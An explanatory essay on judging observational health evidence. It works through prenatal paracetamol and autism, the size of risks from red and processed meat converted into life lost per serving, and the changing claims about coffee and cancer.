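The most direct test is to compare cohort studies with randomised trials of the same question. In 2011 Stanley Young and Alan Karr reviewed 12 trials that tested 52 claims from observational studies, many of them about vitamins. The trials confirmed none of the claims, and for five they showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The collection was small, and critics can fairly say that giving well-fed people a vitamin pill differs from eating a diet rich in that vitamin.

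Lukas Schwingshackl and colleagues (2021) made a broader comparison of 97 matched pairs of pooled trials and pooled cohort studies in nutrition. The two kinds of study roughly agreed on average, with the relative risk in the trials 1.09 times the one in the cohorts. For a new pair, however, the researchers expected the trials' figure to be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.46 times the cohorts' figure. The average agreement is reassuring about cohort studies in general, but much less so about a single relative risk of 1.13, because the usual disagreement between the methods is larger than that effect.

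Trials can also test one step of a causal chain. Cohort researchers have found a link between ultra-processed food and obesity that confounding might explain. But in one trial that O'Neill describes, 20 adults ate about 500 more calories a day during two weeks on an ultra-processed diet than during two weeks on an unprocessed one.

### Paracetamol in pregnancy and autism

Research on paracetamol (called acetaminophen in the US and often sold there as Tylenol) shows how a small increase in risk can remain after one set of adjustments and disappear in a better comparison. Several studies had linked its use in pregnancy to autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children. Ahlqvist, Sjöqvist and colleagues (2024), in *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism*, tested the link in nearly 2.5 million children born in Sweden between 1995 and 2019. Midwives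 had asked the mothers during pregnancy about the medicines they took, and from 2005 the researchers also had prescription records. The team counted 185,909 children, or 7.5%, as exposed.

By age ten, 1.53% of exposed children had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1.33% of unexposed children, an unadjusted difference of 2 cases per 1,000. Adjusting for the mother's illnesses, other medicines, smoking and income, among other factors, reduced the difference to 0.9 per 1,000. The hazard ratio over the whole follow-up was 1.05, with a confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.08. At that stage, this very large study had found a statistically significant increase.

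The E-value for 1.05 is 1.28, which is smaller than several differences the team found between the two groups of mothers. Those who took the drug were 1.5 times as likely to have a psychiatric history, 1.6 times as likely to have obesity and 1.4 times as likely to smoke. The team adjusted for all of these, but could easily have missed other differences of the same size.

Next they compared full siblings whose mother had taken the drug in one pregnancy and not in another. Siblings share their parents, and usually their home and much of their upbringing, so these shared factors can't explain a difference between them. The mother's genes are also the same in both pregnancies. This matters because autism and ADHD run strongly in families, and women with a genetic tendency to ADHD report more pain and take more painkillers. Between siblings, the hazard ratio for autism was 0.98, with an interval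 of 0.93 to 1.04. For ADHD it fell from 1.07 to 0.98.

The team also grouped mothers by the amount they were prescribed. For the highest quarter, who averaged at least 430 mg a day (less than one standard tablet), the association weakened in stages.

| What the comparison took into account | Hazard ratio for autism, highest dose against none |
|---|---|
| Child's year of birth and sex | 1.87 |
| Also the mother's pain, fever and infections, and other painkillers | 1.45 |
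| Also her mental health, smoking, weight, income and other factors | 1.10 |
| Siblings compared with each other | 0.88 |

Differences between the mothers accounted for nearly all of the 1.87 ratio, although its size and clear dose-response pattern would have impressed most readers. Results for other painkillers were similar. The hazard ratio for opioids and autism, for example, fell from 1.15 to 1.06 when siblings were compared, which suggests that the reason for taking a painkiller matters more than which one a woman takes.

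Critics have two serious objections. The first is that the Swedish study missed some mothers' paracetamol use. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy*, a 2026 commentary on the evidence, reports that about half of pregnant women in other studies take the drug. If that is true of Sweden, around 46% of the "unexposed" mothers had taken it too. A real 20% increase would then look like 10%, and a real 10% like 5%. Missed use would shrink an effect without removing it, although sibling comparisons are more sensitive to this error. Ahlqvist and colleagues simulated the problem and concluded that even a lot of missed use was unlikely to produce their sibling result.

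The second objection is that a sibling comparison can hide part of a real effect if the drug harms the child through a biological process that runs in families. The comparison is also less precise because it uses only families in which siblings differ. The Swedish study had enough such families to give a narrow interval, but a smaller study might not.

The Transmitter's *Acetaminophen use during pregnancy does not increase child’s chance of having autism* reports that a few months before the Swedish results came out, a US federal judge ruling on a class action over the drug found too little scientific support for the claim that it causes autism or ADHD.

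At a White House press conference on 22 September 2025, President Donald Trump and his health officials nevertheless linked the drug to autism and said the government would change its label to discourage use in pregnancy (Michigan Public, 2025). The US drugs regulator, the FDA, began the change that day and wrote to doctors. It cited two American studies that found an association, the Nurses' Health Study II and the Boston Birth Cohort, but acknowledged that "a causal relationship has not been established" and that other studies had conflicting results. Neergaard (2025) put that contrast in the headline of *FDA asks doctors to minimize Tylenol in pregnancy*.

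The Boston researchers measured the drug in umbilical cord blood, which avoids relying on memory. Children with the highest levels had more than three times the odds of autism. But the study included only about a thousand births, and cord blood mostly reflects what the mother took shortly before delivery.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, appealed to precaution, saying that most low fevers don't need treatment. But precaution can also be a reason to take paracetamol, because the FDA's own statement warns that high fevers in pregnancy can endanger the child and that aspirin and ibuprofen are known to harm the fetus. CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy doesn’t increase risk of child’s autism or ADHD* describes two studies in which fewer pregnant women took paracetamol after the announcement.

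Four large studies from 2026 or shortly before bear on the question:

- **Japan.** Researchers followed 217,000 children and saw a slight increase, which did not hold up between siblings, as CBS News' *No link between Tylenol use in pregnancy and autism or ADHD* reports.
- **Taiwan.** In two million births the association again disappeared between siblings.
- **Denmark.** Among 1.5 million children the hazard ratio for autism was 1.03, and 1.09 between siblings. Neither was statistically significant, and the researchers thought an increase of more than 12% unlikely, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026).
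- **Hong Kong.** The sibling comparison gave exactly 1.00 for autism, with an interval of 0.91 to 1.11, and 1.01 for ADHD. Drug Topics' *Study Finds No Link Between Prenatal Acetaminophen Use and Autism, ADHD* (2026) adds that higher doses made no difference.

epocrates' *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment* (2026) reports that in the Taiwanese sibling comparison, the hazard ratio for autism was 1.75 when only the older sibling had been exposed and 0.74 when only the younger had been. The older child was therefore diagnosed more often in both kinds of family. If birth order multiplies the rate by the same factor in both, multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root cancels its effect. This leaves a hazard ratio of about 1.14 for the drug, with a rough interval of 0.9 to 1.4. The same calculation gives 1.00 for ADHD. The Taiwanese team concluded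 that bias prevents firm conclusions from their sibling design. This is a fair warning about the method, which the Swedish team's checks answered for autism but not fully for ADHD.

In the newest review, published in October 2026, the associations with prenatal acetaminophen shrank when the reviewers kept only the best studies, though small associations remained in some analyses (Dolan, 2026, *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen*). The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine still recommends acetaminophen as the first choice for pain and fever in pregnancy, according to The Highland County Press' *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy*.

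Ordinary use now looks very unlikely to have a large effect. An increase of a few percent is harder to exclude, and so is some harm from heavy use at a particular stage of pregnancy, which researchers couldn't test with the Swedish records. At the Swedish baseline, even the 12% increase that the Danish team treated as a ceiling would mean only 1.6 extra cases per 1,000 children by age ten.

### Discounting for doubt

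Readers don't have to decide whether an effect is real before using the number. They can weight it:

**expected harm = probability that the effect is causal × size of the effect if it is.**

The second factor comes from the methods in the earlier sections, but the first is a judgement, so it helps to have a starting point. In the comments under the Slate Star Codex post on meat, one reader asked how far to discount a study that could be wrong in either direction. The writer Gwern replied that errors are mostly exaggerations, because of selective publication and weak methods, and suggested that about a third of correlations are causal. He based this rough figure on papers that compare correlations with later trials. Young and Karr's 52 failures would suggest a lower figure, and Schwingshackl's 97 pairs perhaps a higher one.

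If paracetamol does cause an increase, the adjusted Swedish analysis puts it at 0.9 extra cases per 1,000. A starting probability of one third that the link is causal means odds of 1 to 2. The sibling results lower those odds. If the sibling method worked perfectly, the Swedish result of 0.98 would be about 15 times as likely with a harmless drug as with one that raised the rate by 5%. If missed use and the problems in Taiwan reduce that ratio to five, the odds fall to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

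The expected harm is therefore 0.09 × 0.9, or about 0.08 extra cases per 1,000 children. That is 8 per 100,000, on top of the 1,330 per 100,000 who would be diagnosed by age ten anyway.

The 9% could easily be several times too high or too low. Ignoring the sibling studies would keep the probability at a third and give 30 extra cases per 100,000, while trusting them fully might lower it to 2% and give 2 extra cases. Missed use could also double the size of the effect. Treating an association as either causal or not is a simplification too, since part of it can be real and the rest confounding. A third would be much too low a starting point for a food that expert panels have judged to cause cancer, as IARC's did for processed meat.

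For a woman with a high fever, the choice barely depends on which of these probabilities is right, because even a risk of 30 in 100,000 is small compared with the risk the fever itself poses to the child.

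## How large are the claimed risks of red and processed meat?

Processed meat is meat preserved by curing, salting, smoking or other methods, such as bacon, ham, salami and hot dogs. Red meat is meat that is dark before cooking, mainly beef, lamb and pork, and includes fresh mince and homemade burgers. IARC's 18% increase in bowel cancer risk was for each 50 g of processed meat eaten a day. For red meat, which IARC classed as only a probable cause, the increase was 17% for each 100 g a day, according to Fred Hutch's *WHO classifies red meat 'probably carcinogenic'* (2015).

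The link with bowel cancer also has a plausible mechanism. *Bacon, sandwich ham and salami* (Patrick and Johnson, 2019) describes three kinds of chemical that can damage cells in the bowel: haem, the pigment that makes meat red; nitrates and nitrites, which keep processed meat fresh; and compounds that form when meat cooks at high temperatures. Most of the remaining doubt about processed meat and bowel cancer is therefore about how large the effect is, though it is still unclear whether there is any effect on other diseases.

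### Extra cases of bowel cancer

Spiegelhalter calculated that, in the UK, the 18% increase in bowel cancer risk means about one extra case per 100 people who eat processed meat every day throughout their lives. UK Biobank's *Moderate meat eaters at risk of bowel cancer* puts the lifetime risk at 1 in 15 for men and 1 in 18 for women, so the increase is 1.2 cases per 100 men and 1.0 per 100 women.

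These baselines already include people who eat processed meat. Cancer Research UK avoided this problem by comparing light and heavy eaters. English and Slevin quote its figures of 61 cases per 1,000 people overall and about 56 per 1,000 among those who eat the least processed meat. The charity's figure for those who eat the most was 66. The difference between the lightest and heaviest eaters is 10 per 1,000, which is again one in 100.

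English and Slevin estimate that 7.9% of Australians who eat no processed meat will get bowel cancer by age 85, compared with 9.3% of those who eat 50 g a day, or 1.4 extra cases per 100 people. These figures assume an average risk of 8.2%. By age 65 the risks are 2.9% and 3.4%, so nearly two-thirds of the extra cases occur after 65. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's newer estimate of the average risk by age 85 is 4.8%, which would reduce the 1.4 extra cases to about 0.8.

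Most people also eat less than 50 g a day. Abar, O’Connell and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of food processing and dietary risk factors with colorectal cancer incidence*, report that people ate an average of 20 g of ultra-processed meat products a day in a large American cohort and 36 g in a European one. At 20 g a day, the log-linear formula lowers the relative increase in risk from 18% to about 7%, which is 0.4 extra cases per 100 people.

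### From one extra case to a minute per serving

An extra case of cancer isn't yet a quantity of lost life. When the exposure affects a single disease, the conversion is

**life lost = extra cases × (share fatal × years lost per death + allowance for illness).**

In 2015, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, estimated how much life people lose on average by eating bacon daily. He started from one extra cancer case per 100 daily eaters and assumed that 40% of cases are fatal, which gives a 0.4% chance of dying from a cancer that the person would otherwise not have had. The average age at diagnosis was 69 and life expectancy was 79, so he counted ten lost years per death. A 0.4% chance of losing ten years is an average loss of about two weeks.

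He then assumed that every case, fatal or not, causes distress equivalent to losing two years of life. That adds another week, for a total of three. Three weeks spread over a lifetime of daily servings is about a minute per serving.

His estimate of ten years lost per death is too low. People who reach 69 can expect to live to about 85, because the average life expectancy of 79 includes everyone who died younger. But people who die of bowel cancer often do so some years after diagnosis, which reduces the years lost. On current UK life tables, a 75-year-old has about 12 years left, and people who die of the disease in their fifties lose far more, so 13 years is a reasonable average.

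The fatal share hardly changes. Bowel Cancer UK counted almost 42,000 diagnoses a year in 2019, when about 16,500 people a year were dying of the disease, or 39%. (This compares deaths and diagnoses in the same year, and most of those deaths followed earlier diagnoses, but it is close enough here.)

| Step | Alexander, 2015 | UK figures |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cases per 100 daily eaters | 1 | 1 |
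| Share fatal | 40% | 39% |
| Years lost per death | 10 | 13 |
| Average loss from deaths | 15 days | 19 days |
| Allowance for illness | 7 days | 7 days |
| Total | 22 days | 26 days |
| Servings | 29,000 (80 years) | 18,000 (50 years) |
| Loss per serving | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

The doubling from one minute to two comes mostly from the number of servings. Few people eat bacon every day from birth, so the last column is based on 50 years of daily bacon.

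We can check the 19 days with the Gompertz rule from the section on death rates. Bowel cancer causes about 2.7% of UK deaths, so an 18% increase in those deaths raises the total death rate by about 0.5%. Dividing 0.005 by 0.095 gives 0.052 years, which is also 19 days.

### An hour per bacon sandwich

Spiegelhalter told the BBC that, if the studies are right, someone who eats a bacon sandwich every day would live two years less on average than someone who doesn't. Slate Star Codex quotes his conversion of this to an hour of life lost per sandwich. The conversion uses studies in which a daily serving of processed meat was associated with a death rate about 20% higher, which corresponds to 1.9 years of life lost under the Gompertz rule.

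Spiegelhalter's figure of an hour lost per sandwich is about 60 times Alexander's figure of a minute. Their total losses, two years for Spiegelhalter and three weeks for Alexander, differ by a factor of about 35. The rest of the gap is there because Alexander divided his total by 29,000 sandwiches, while two years at an hour a sandwich means about 17,500.

Alexander looked only at bowel cancer, while Spiegelhalter included deaths from every cause. Bowel cancer accounts for only about half a percentage point of the 20% increase in the death rate. If the whole 20% is real, processed meat must also kill people through heart disease, stroke, other cancers or something else.

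The increases in deaths from those diseases don't obviously add up to 20%. Ren, Ablimit and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of epidemiological evidence on processed meat intake*, collected published meta-analyses and found that one daily serving was associated with 15% more cardiovascular deaths and 8% more cancer deaths. In the UK, cardiovascular disease causes about 25% of deaths and cancer about 28%. Together, the two increases would therefore raise the total death rate by 0.25 × 15% + 0.28 × 8%, or about 6%.

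For total deaths to be 20% higher in people who eat processed meat daily, deaths from all other causes, including dementia, lung disease and accidents, would have to be about 30% more common. Bacon seems unlikely to increase these more than it increases heart disease, but smoking, drinking or poverty plausibly would. The 30% is rough because it combines studies of different populations, but it suggests that much of the 20% increase comes from other differences between people who eat processed meat daily and people who don't.

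The Harvard study of 2012 shows how that could happen. According to Straight Statistics' *Cut red meat?*, the men who ate the most red meat were three times as likely to smoke as those who ate the least. They also drank considerably more. Suppose 15% of the heaviest meat eaters and 5% of the lightest smoked, and that smoking multiplies the death rate by 2.2. Smoking alone would then make the heavy eaters' death rate 11% higher. The researchers adjusted for smoking, which should remove most of that difference. But a little may remain from each habit they measured imperfectly, and the unhealthy habits went together in this group.

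The diet data were also doubtful. Straight Statistics found it odd that the women reported eating more red meat than the men in every fifth of the intake ranking. The fifth of women who ate the least red meat still averaged half a portion a day, so their death rate is weak evidence about people who eat none.

Pooled estimates of the increase in deaths from all causes are below 20%. In a meta-analysis of 15 studies and 1.7 million people that Ren and colleagues include, the death rate was 15% higher in people who ate the most processed meat than in those who ate the least, and 5% higher in people who ate any than in those who ate none. By the Gompertz rule, these increases are equivalent to being about a year and a half older and about six months older. Ren and colleagues rate the certainty of both results as very low.

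### The advice to carry on eating meat

In October 2019 a research group called NutriRECS published five reviews and a guideline in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Bradley Johnston, then at Dalhousie University in Canada, led the work. The guideline panel advised adults to keep eating as much red and processed meat as they already did. Eleven of its 14 members voted for this recommendation, which the panel labelled weak because it had little confidence in the evidence.

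The reviewers had estimated the effect of eating three fewer servings a week. Over a lifetime, there would be about seven fewer cancer deaths per 1,000 people who cut red meat by that much, and about eight fewer per 1,000 who cut processed meat. The group called these reductions in risk very small.

At 13 years lost per death, eight deaths per 1,000 people is an average loss of 38 days per person. That is more than the 26 days calculated above for bowel cancer, even though it comes from three servings a week instead of seven. The loss is about 7 minutes per serving, higher than for bowel cancer mainly because it includes deaths from all cancers. The group's estimates were no more reassuring than other people's. It based its advice on doubt that the effect was real and on its judgment that most people wouldn't give up meat for a benefit of that size.

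Frank Hu, Walter Willett and other nutrition researchers at Harvard objected strongly, arguing that the group had used a rating system, GRADE, suited to drug trials. GRADE starts randomised trials at "high" certainty and cohort studies at "low", so research on lifelong diets is rarely rated highly. Supporters of GRADE reply that reviewers can raise the rating when an effect is large or clearly rises with dose, which is how the evidence on smoking is rated high.

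Critics also pointed out that one of the reviews, which covered randomised trials, relied heavily on the Women's Health Initiative. That trial tested a low-fat diet, and its two groups of women differed little in how much red meat they ate. This is the strongest objection, because a trial that barely changes meat intake can't show whether meat affects health.

Others complained that the panel had deliberately left out climate and animal welfare, and that Johnston hadn't disclosed earlier food-industry funding. The journal later added a disclosure about funding from an agricultural agency at Texas A&M University. *JAMA* reported that some of the critics had links to companies selling plant-based foods.

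The panel's scepticism about the size of the effect was reasonable, but its advice to continue eating meat doesn't follow from that for everyone. The risk is small and uncertain, so people can reasonably decide whether to give up a daily ham sandwich or bacon based on how much they would miss it.

### What two stars mean

Researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle have tried to combine the size of a risk and the certainty of the evidence in one number. Their method, called Burden of Proof, fits a flexible curve to all the cohort studies instead of assuming that risk rises by the same factor with each extra gram. It widens the uncertainty interval to allow for disagreement among the studies, then takes the edge of that interval closest to no effect and averages it over the range of intakes common in the studies. The result is the smallest average effect that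 fits the evidence reasonably well.

Lescinsky, Afshin and colleagues (2022), in *Health effects associated with consumption of unprocessed red meat*, applied this to fresh red meat. They linked it to at least 6% more bowel cancer, 3% more breast cancer, and 1% more type 2 diabetes and ischaemic heart disease (the kind caused by narrowed arteries), but found no evidence of a link with either main type of stroke. Their central estimate for bowel cancer was 30% more at 50 g a day, with an interval from 1% to 64%.

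For the six diseases together, risk was lowest at zero intake, but the uncertainty interval for the lowest-risk intake ran from 0 to 200 g a day. Existing recommendations also vary widely, and the team lists one limit of 14 g a day, another of 50 to 70 g, and the NutriRECS advice, which sets no limit.

Three years later Haile, Harding and McGlaughlin (2025), in *Health effects associated with consumption of processed meat, sugar-sweetened beverages*, reported at least 11% more type 2 diabetes and 7% more bowel cancer from processed meat. These minimums are averages over intakes from under 1 g to about 55 g a day, so the minimum increase at 50 g is probably somewhat higher. The central estimates at 50 g a day were increases of 30% for diabetes and 26% for bowel cancer, according to Think Global Health. Risk rose fastest at low intakes, and the researchers found no clearly safe amount.

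All these links got two stars out of five, which the institute describes as weak evidence. That description is a little misleading because the team awards stars by the logarithm of the minimum effect. Converting the star thresholds back from logarithms gives the increases in risk below.

| Stars | Minimum increase in risk | Official meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | No evidence of association |
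| 2 | up to 15% | Weak evidence |
| 3 | 15% to 51% | Moderate evidence |
| 4 | 51% to 86% | Strong evidence |
| 5 | more than 86% | Very strong evidence |

An exposure known for certain to raise a risk by exactly 10% would get at most two stars. The two-star rating for processed meat and bowel cancer therefore doesn't contradict IARC, which graded only the evidence that there is an effect.

### Newer estimates for bowel cancer

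The British headlines of 2019 about a 20% rise in bowel cancer came from a study of half a million volunteers in UK Biobank. Patrick and Johnson give later figures, from almost seven years of follow-up. Among people who ate less than 11 g of red and processed meat a day, 45 in 10,000 got bowel cancer. Among those who averaged 79 g, there were 14 more cases per 10,000, an increase of about a third. Over ten years that would be about 2 extra cases per 1,000 people.

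The same Oxford researchers also gave separate results for the two kinds of meat. The Cancer Epidemiology Unit's *Moderate meat eaters at risk of bowel cancer* reports a 19% increase in risk for every 25 g of processed meat a day. This compounds to 42% for 50 g, more than twice IARC's figure. The estimate may be higher partly because the team used more detailed diet records to estimate what each group really ate, which makes random error less likely to hide an effect. It may also be higher by chance, since the other large studies mostly give lower figures.

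Abar and colleagues published one of the largest studies of meat and bowel cancer in October 2026. They followed 461,682 Americans aged 50 to 71 for a median of 18.8 years and counted 10,075 bowel cancers. Each daily serving of ultra-processed meat was associated with an 8% increase in bowel cancer risk (interval 2% to 14%), and each serving of other meat with a 4% increase.

Their servings are per 1,000 calories, so someone who eats 2,000 calories a day would need two servings a day to reach the 8%. If a serving is one ounce, as in the US government database the team used, two servings weigh about 57 g, and the effect is less than half of IARC's. But participants reported their diet only once, in the mid-1990s, and any changes since then would tend to weaken the association.

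In the same study, people who ate the most ultra-processed frozen desserts and milk drinks had 18% *less* bowel cancer than people who ate the least. The researchers attribute this to calcium, which other studies also link to lower risk. They may well be right, but people who eat a lot of ice cream or bacon probably differ from other people in many ways, so the study's result for meat calls for caution.

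The table applies each estimate for 50 g of processed meat a day to the people in the UK who eat the least of it, whose lifetime risk is 5.6%.

| Estimate | Increase in bowel cancer | Extra cases per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Haile and colleagues, minimum | 7% | 0.4 |
| Ren and colleagues, pooled studies | 17% | 1.0 |
| IARC, 2015 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Think Global Health, central estimate from the same 2025 study | 26% | 1.5 |
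| Cancer Epidemiology Unit, UK Biobank | 42% | 2.4 |

After ten more years of research, IARC's 18% is still near the middle of the estimates. The evidence is weaker for unprocessed red meat, which had no significant link with any of the diseases in the meta-analyses that Ren and colleagues compared.

### Diabetes adds more cases than cancer

Type 2 diabetes is much more common than bowel cancer. In the cohorts reviewed by Lescinsky and colleagues, 1.62 million people had 58,364 new cases of diabetes over an average of 11.6 years, a baseline of about 31 per 1,000 people in ten years. For bowel cancer, 2.41 million people had 14,672 new cases over 8 years, a baseline of 7.6 per 1,000 in ten years.

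| Disease | Ten-year baseline per 1,000 | Extra cases, minimum increase | Extra cases, central estimate at 50 g a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 31 | 3.4 (11%) | 9.3 (30%) |
| Bowel cancer | 7.6 | 0.5 (7%) | 2.0 (26%) |

On either estimate, a group of people who eat processed meat daily would have about five or six extra cases of diabetes for each extra case of bowel cancer. Yet the news coverage in 2015 was almost entirely about cancer, because that was what IARC had assessed.

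The size of the diabetes effect is less certain. DW's *Eating processed meats raises type 2 diabetes risk* (2024) reports a 15% increase in risk for 50 g of processed meat a day, from a study of nearly two million people. *Health and environmental impacts of shifting to plant-based analogues* uses 37% for the same amount, and Ren and colleagues found a meta-analysis that reported 46%. These increases correspond to about 5 to 14 extra cases per 1,000 people over ten years.

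Body weight is one likely source of disagreement. The researchers adjusted the 15% figure for age, sex and body mass. Adjusting for body mass removes some of the real effect if processed meat causes diabetes partly by making people heavier, but not adjusting for it exaggerates the effect if heavier people just eat more processed meat. Cohort data alone can't easily show which is happening.

Estimating the life lost to diabetes requires the lifetime risk of developing it. Edward Gregg and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in 2014 that about 40% of Americans would develop diabetes. Because that baseline is high, the calculation needs the hazard ratio formula. An 11% higher rate raises the lifetime risk to 1 − 0.6^1.11, or 43.3%, which is 3.3 extra cases per 100 people. A 30% higher rate adds 8.5 cases per 100.

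Someone who has diabetes at 50 dies about six years early on average. Most people develop it later and lose less, so suppose that each case costs four years. The average loss to daily eaters is then 48 days on the minimum estimate and about four months on the central one, or 4 to 10 minutes per serving. Both are well above the two minutes for bowel cancer. (The four years is a guess, and part of the loss may come from obesity and not from the diabetes.)

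### From under a minute to almost an hour

To make the estimates comparable, the next table gives each one as the average loss to someone who eats 50 g of processed meat every day for 50 years.

| What the estimate counts | Life lost | Loss per serving |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer, 7% increase | 10 days | under 1 minute |
| Bowel cancer, 18% increase | 26 days | 2 minutes |
| Bowel cancer, 18%, and diabetes, 11% | 74 days | 6 minutes |
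| All cancer and cardiovascular deaths, pooled studies | 7 months | 18 minutes |
| All deaths, 20% increase | 1.9 years | 55 minutes |

The bottom of the range assumes that processed meat harms people only through bowel cancer, and that the true effect is the smallest the studies allow. The first assumption probably understates the harm, since several large analyses also link processed meat to diabetes. The top of the range relies on the less plausible assumptions that processed meat causes every extra death among people who eat it, including deaths from diseases it has no known connection with, and that the increased risk lasts for life.

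Weighting the estimates by how likely they are to be causal gives a figure in between. IARC's verdict justifies counting the two minutes for bowel cancer almost in full. The pooled studies add about 16 minutes for other cancers and cardiovascular disease, which includes many of the deaths that diabetes causes. If about a third of that is causal, as Gwern's rule of thumb from the last section suggests, it adds 5 or 6 minutes. The total is 7 or 8 minutes of life lost per serving, or about three months for someone who has a serving every day. If harm is proportional to the amount, someone who has two servings a week would lose a little under a month.

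## What does the history of claims about coffee show?

Claims about coffee have changed much more than claims about processed meat. In 1981 researchers linked coffee to nearly three times the usual risk of pancreatic cancer. Later studies found no extra risk, and in recent ones coffee drinkers tend to live longer than other people.

### Coffee and the pancreas

In *Coffee and Cancer of the Pancreas* (1981), MacMahon, Yen and colleagues asked 369 patients with pancreatic cancer and 644 other hospital patients how much coffee, tea, alcohol and tobacco they used. This was a *case-control study*, in which researchers compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of people who don't (the controls). It is much quicker than a cohort study when the disease is rare, but the result depends on whether the controls have ordinary habits.

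After adjustment for smoking, people who drank up to two cups of coffee a day had 1.8 times the pancreatic cancer risk of people who drank none (confidence interval 1.0 to 3.0). For three or more cups, the ratio was 2.7 (1.6 to 4.7). The team wanted other data before coffee was seriously considered a cause, but estimated that it might account for up to half of all cases. Brian MacMahon, the Harvard epidemiologist who led the study, gave up coffee himself. He explained in an interview for The Epi Monitor's *Coffee and Pancreatic Cancer* that, if forced to a black or white answer, he thought the link "more likely black than white".

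To see what the ratios would have meant, we need the risk in people who drink no coffee. The average American's lifetime risk of pancreatic cancer is about 1.7%, according to SEER, though the yearly rate was a little lower in 1981. If coffee caused half of all cases, the risk without it would be about 0.85%.

| Coffee a day | Relative risk | Lifetime risk | Extra cases per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
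| None | 1 | 0.85% | – |
| Up to two cups | 1.8 | 1.5% | 7 |
| Three cups or more | 2.7 | 2.3% | 14 |

Multiplying the 1.7% by 2.7 would give 4.6%, twice the right figure, because most of the people behind the average already drink coffee.

So an increase of 170% would have added about 14 cases per 1,000 people, not far above the 10 per 1,000 that an 18% increase in bowel cancer adds for daily bacon eaters. Pancreatic cancer is deadlier, though, and in 1981 only 2% or 3% of patients survived for five years. If each death took 13 years off a life, as in the bowel cancer estimate, three cups a day would have shortened the average drinker's life by about ten weeks, or roughly two minutes a cup.

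### What went wrong

The most popular explanation is that the controls included too few coffee drinkers. Martin, in *Example*, a teaching page about the study, points out that they were other patients of the same doctors, most of whom were gastroenterologists. Many of those patients had stomach or bowel trouble, which often leads people to give up coffee. The team had also excluded controls with diseases linked to smoking or alcohol, which removed more coffee drinkers because smokers and drinkers tend to like coffee.

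A fairly small number of controls who had quit coffee because of stomach trouble could change the result. *Pancreas cancer and coffee and tea consumption* (Kinlen and McPherson, 1984) reports that only 20 of the people with cancer and 88 of the controls drank no coffee. From those counts, the unadjusted odds ratio for drinking any coffee is about 2.8. If 40 of those 88 controls had drunk coffee until their stomach trouble began, counting them as drinkers would lower the odds ratio to 1.4.

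MacMahon replied that his team had asked about the coffee patients drank before they became ill. He also told The Epi Monitor that the link weakened but remained when they left out the patients with digestive disorders. Kinlen and McPherson noted that the link also appeared when the controls were cancer patients. But MacMahon's team had excluded people with smoking-related diseases from all the controls, which could explain part of the link. Chance could explain some of the rest, since only 20 of the cases didn't drink coffee.

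The earlier advice about large relative risks needs a qualification here. The E-value for a relative risk of 2.7 is 4.8, so a confounder would have to be very strong to explain it. But the E-value covers only confounding, and the main suspected problem in this study was how the team chose its controls.

### The failures to confirm it

Kinlen and McPherson used interviews from the early 1950s to compare 216 British patients who had pancreatic cancer with 432 people who had other cancers. Daily coffee drinkers had 0.9 times the risk of people who never drank coffee (0.6 to 1.4). Unexpectedly, people who drank at least three cups of tea a day had more than twice the risk of people who drank less. Kinlen and McPherson had no good explanation until their article was in proof, when new data suggested that pancreatic cancer makes people slightly thirstier, so the disease may have led patients to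 drink more tea.

In 1985 another team, led by Ellen Gold, found controls by dialling random telephone numbers. Martin's counts from that study give an odds ratio of 1.4, which chance could explain. A year later MacMahon's own group reported on its follow-up study in *Coffee and pancreatic cancer (chapter 2)* (Hsieh, MacMahon and colleagues, 1986). The group found a slight increase in risk among the heaviest drinkers but did not confirm the earlier link.

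Large cohort studies settled most of the remaining doubt about coffee and pancreatic cancer. In one study of 457,366 Americans, coffee drinkers had more pancreatic cancer, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted carefully for smoking (HMH Maestro, *Coffee And The Pancreas*, 2025). Studying people who have never smoked is a better way to deal with smoking. *Coffee and pancreatic cancer risk among never‐smokers* (Zhou, Kuan and colleagues, 2018) followed 309,797 never-smoking women in Britain for about 14 years and counted 962 cases. Women who drank five or more cups a day had 0.87 times the risk of non-drinkers (interval 0.64 to 1.18). Pooling this study with three smaller ones gave a relative risk of 1.00 for two or more cups a day (interval 0.86 to 1.17). Even a relative risk of 1.17 would mean only about 3 extra cases per 1,000 people over a lifetime.

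For a while the claim reversed. *Coffee Consumption and Pancreatic Cancer Risk* (Ran, Wang and Sun, 2016) pooled 20 cohort studies and reported 25% less pancreatic cancer in the heaviest coffee drinkers. Two years later, a meta-analysis of 13 cohorts found 8% more, with a confidence interval that included no effect. The protection also disappears among people who never smoked, so it would be inconsistent to reject the earlier relative risk of 2.7 but accept the 0.75.

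### Bladder cancer and very hot drinks

In 1991 IARC classified coffee as "possibly carcinogenic" (Group 2B) because of limited evidence that it caused bladder cancer. In 2016 a panel of 23 scientists reviewed more than 1,000 studies and moved it to Group 3 (IARC, 2016). IARC's *Q&A on Monographs Volume 116* (2018) explains that many early studies had not properly accounted for smoking, a major cause of bladder cancer.

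In the cohort that Zhou and colleagues drew on, 26% of women who drank five or more cups a day smoked, against 11% of those who drank none. If smoking triples the risk of bladder cancer, that difference alone would give the heavy coffee drinkers a relative risk of 1.52 ÷ 1.22, or about 1.25, compared with non-drinkers, even if coffee had no effect.

The panel found too little evidence to reach a conclusion on more than 20 cancers, but it judged coffee unlikely to cause cancer of the pancreas, breast or prostate. Coffee drinkers had fewer cancers of the liver and the lining of the womb.

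At the same meeting the panel classed drinks above 65 °C as "probably carcinogenic". Studies in China, Iran, Turkey and South America had linked tea and maté, drunk at about 70 °C, to cancer of the oesophagus, and the risk seemed to come from the temperature rather than the drink. Typical British or American coffee is nearer 60 °C, so it was unclear whether the finding applied to it.

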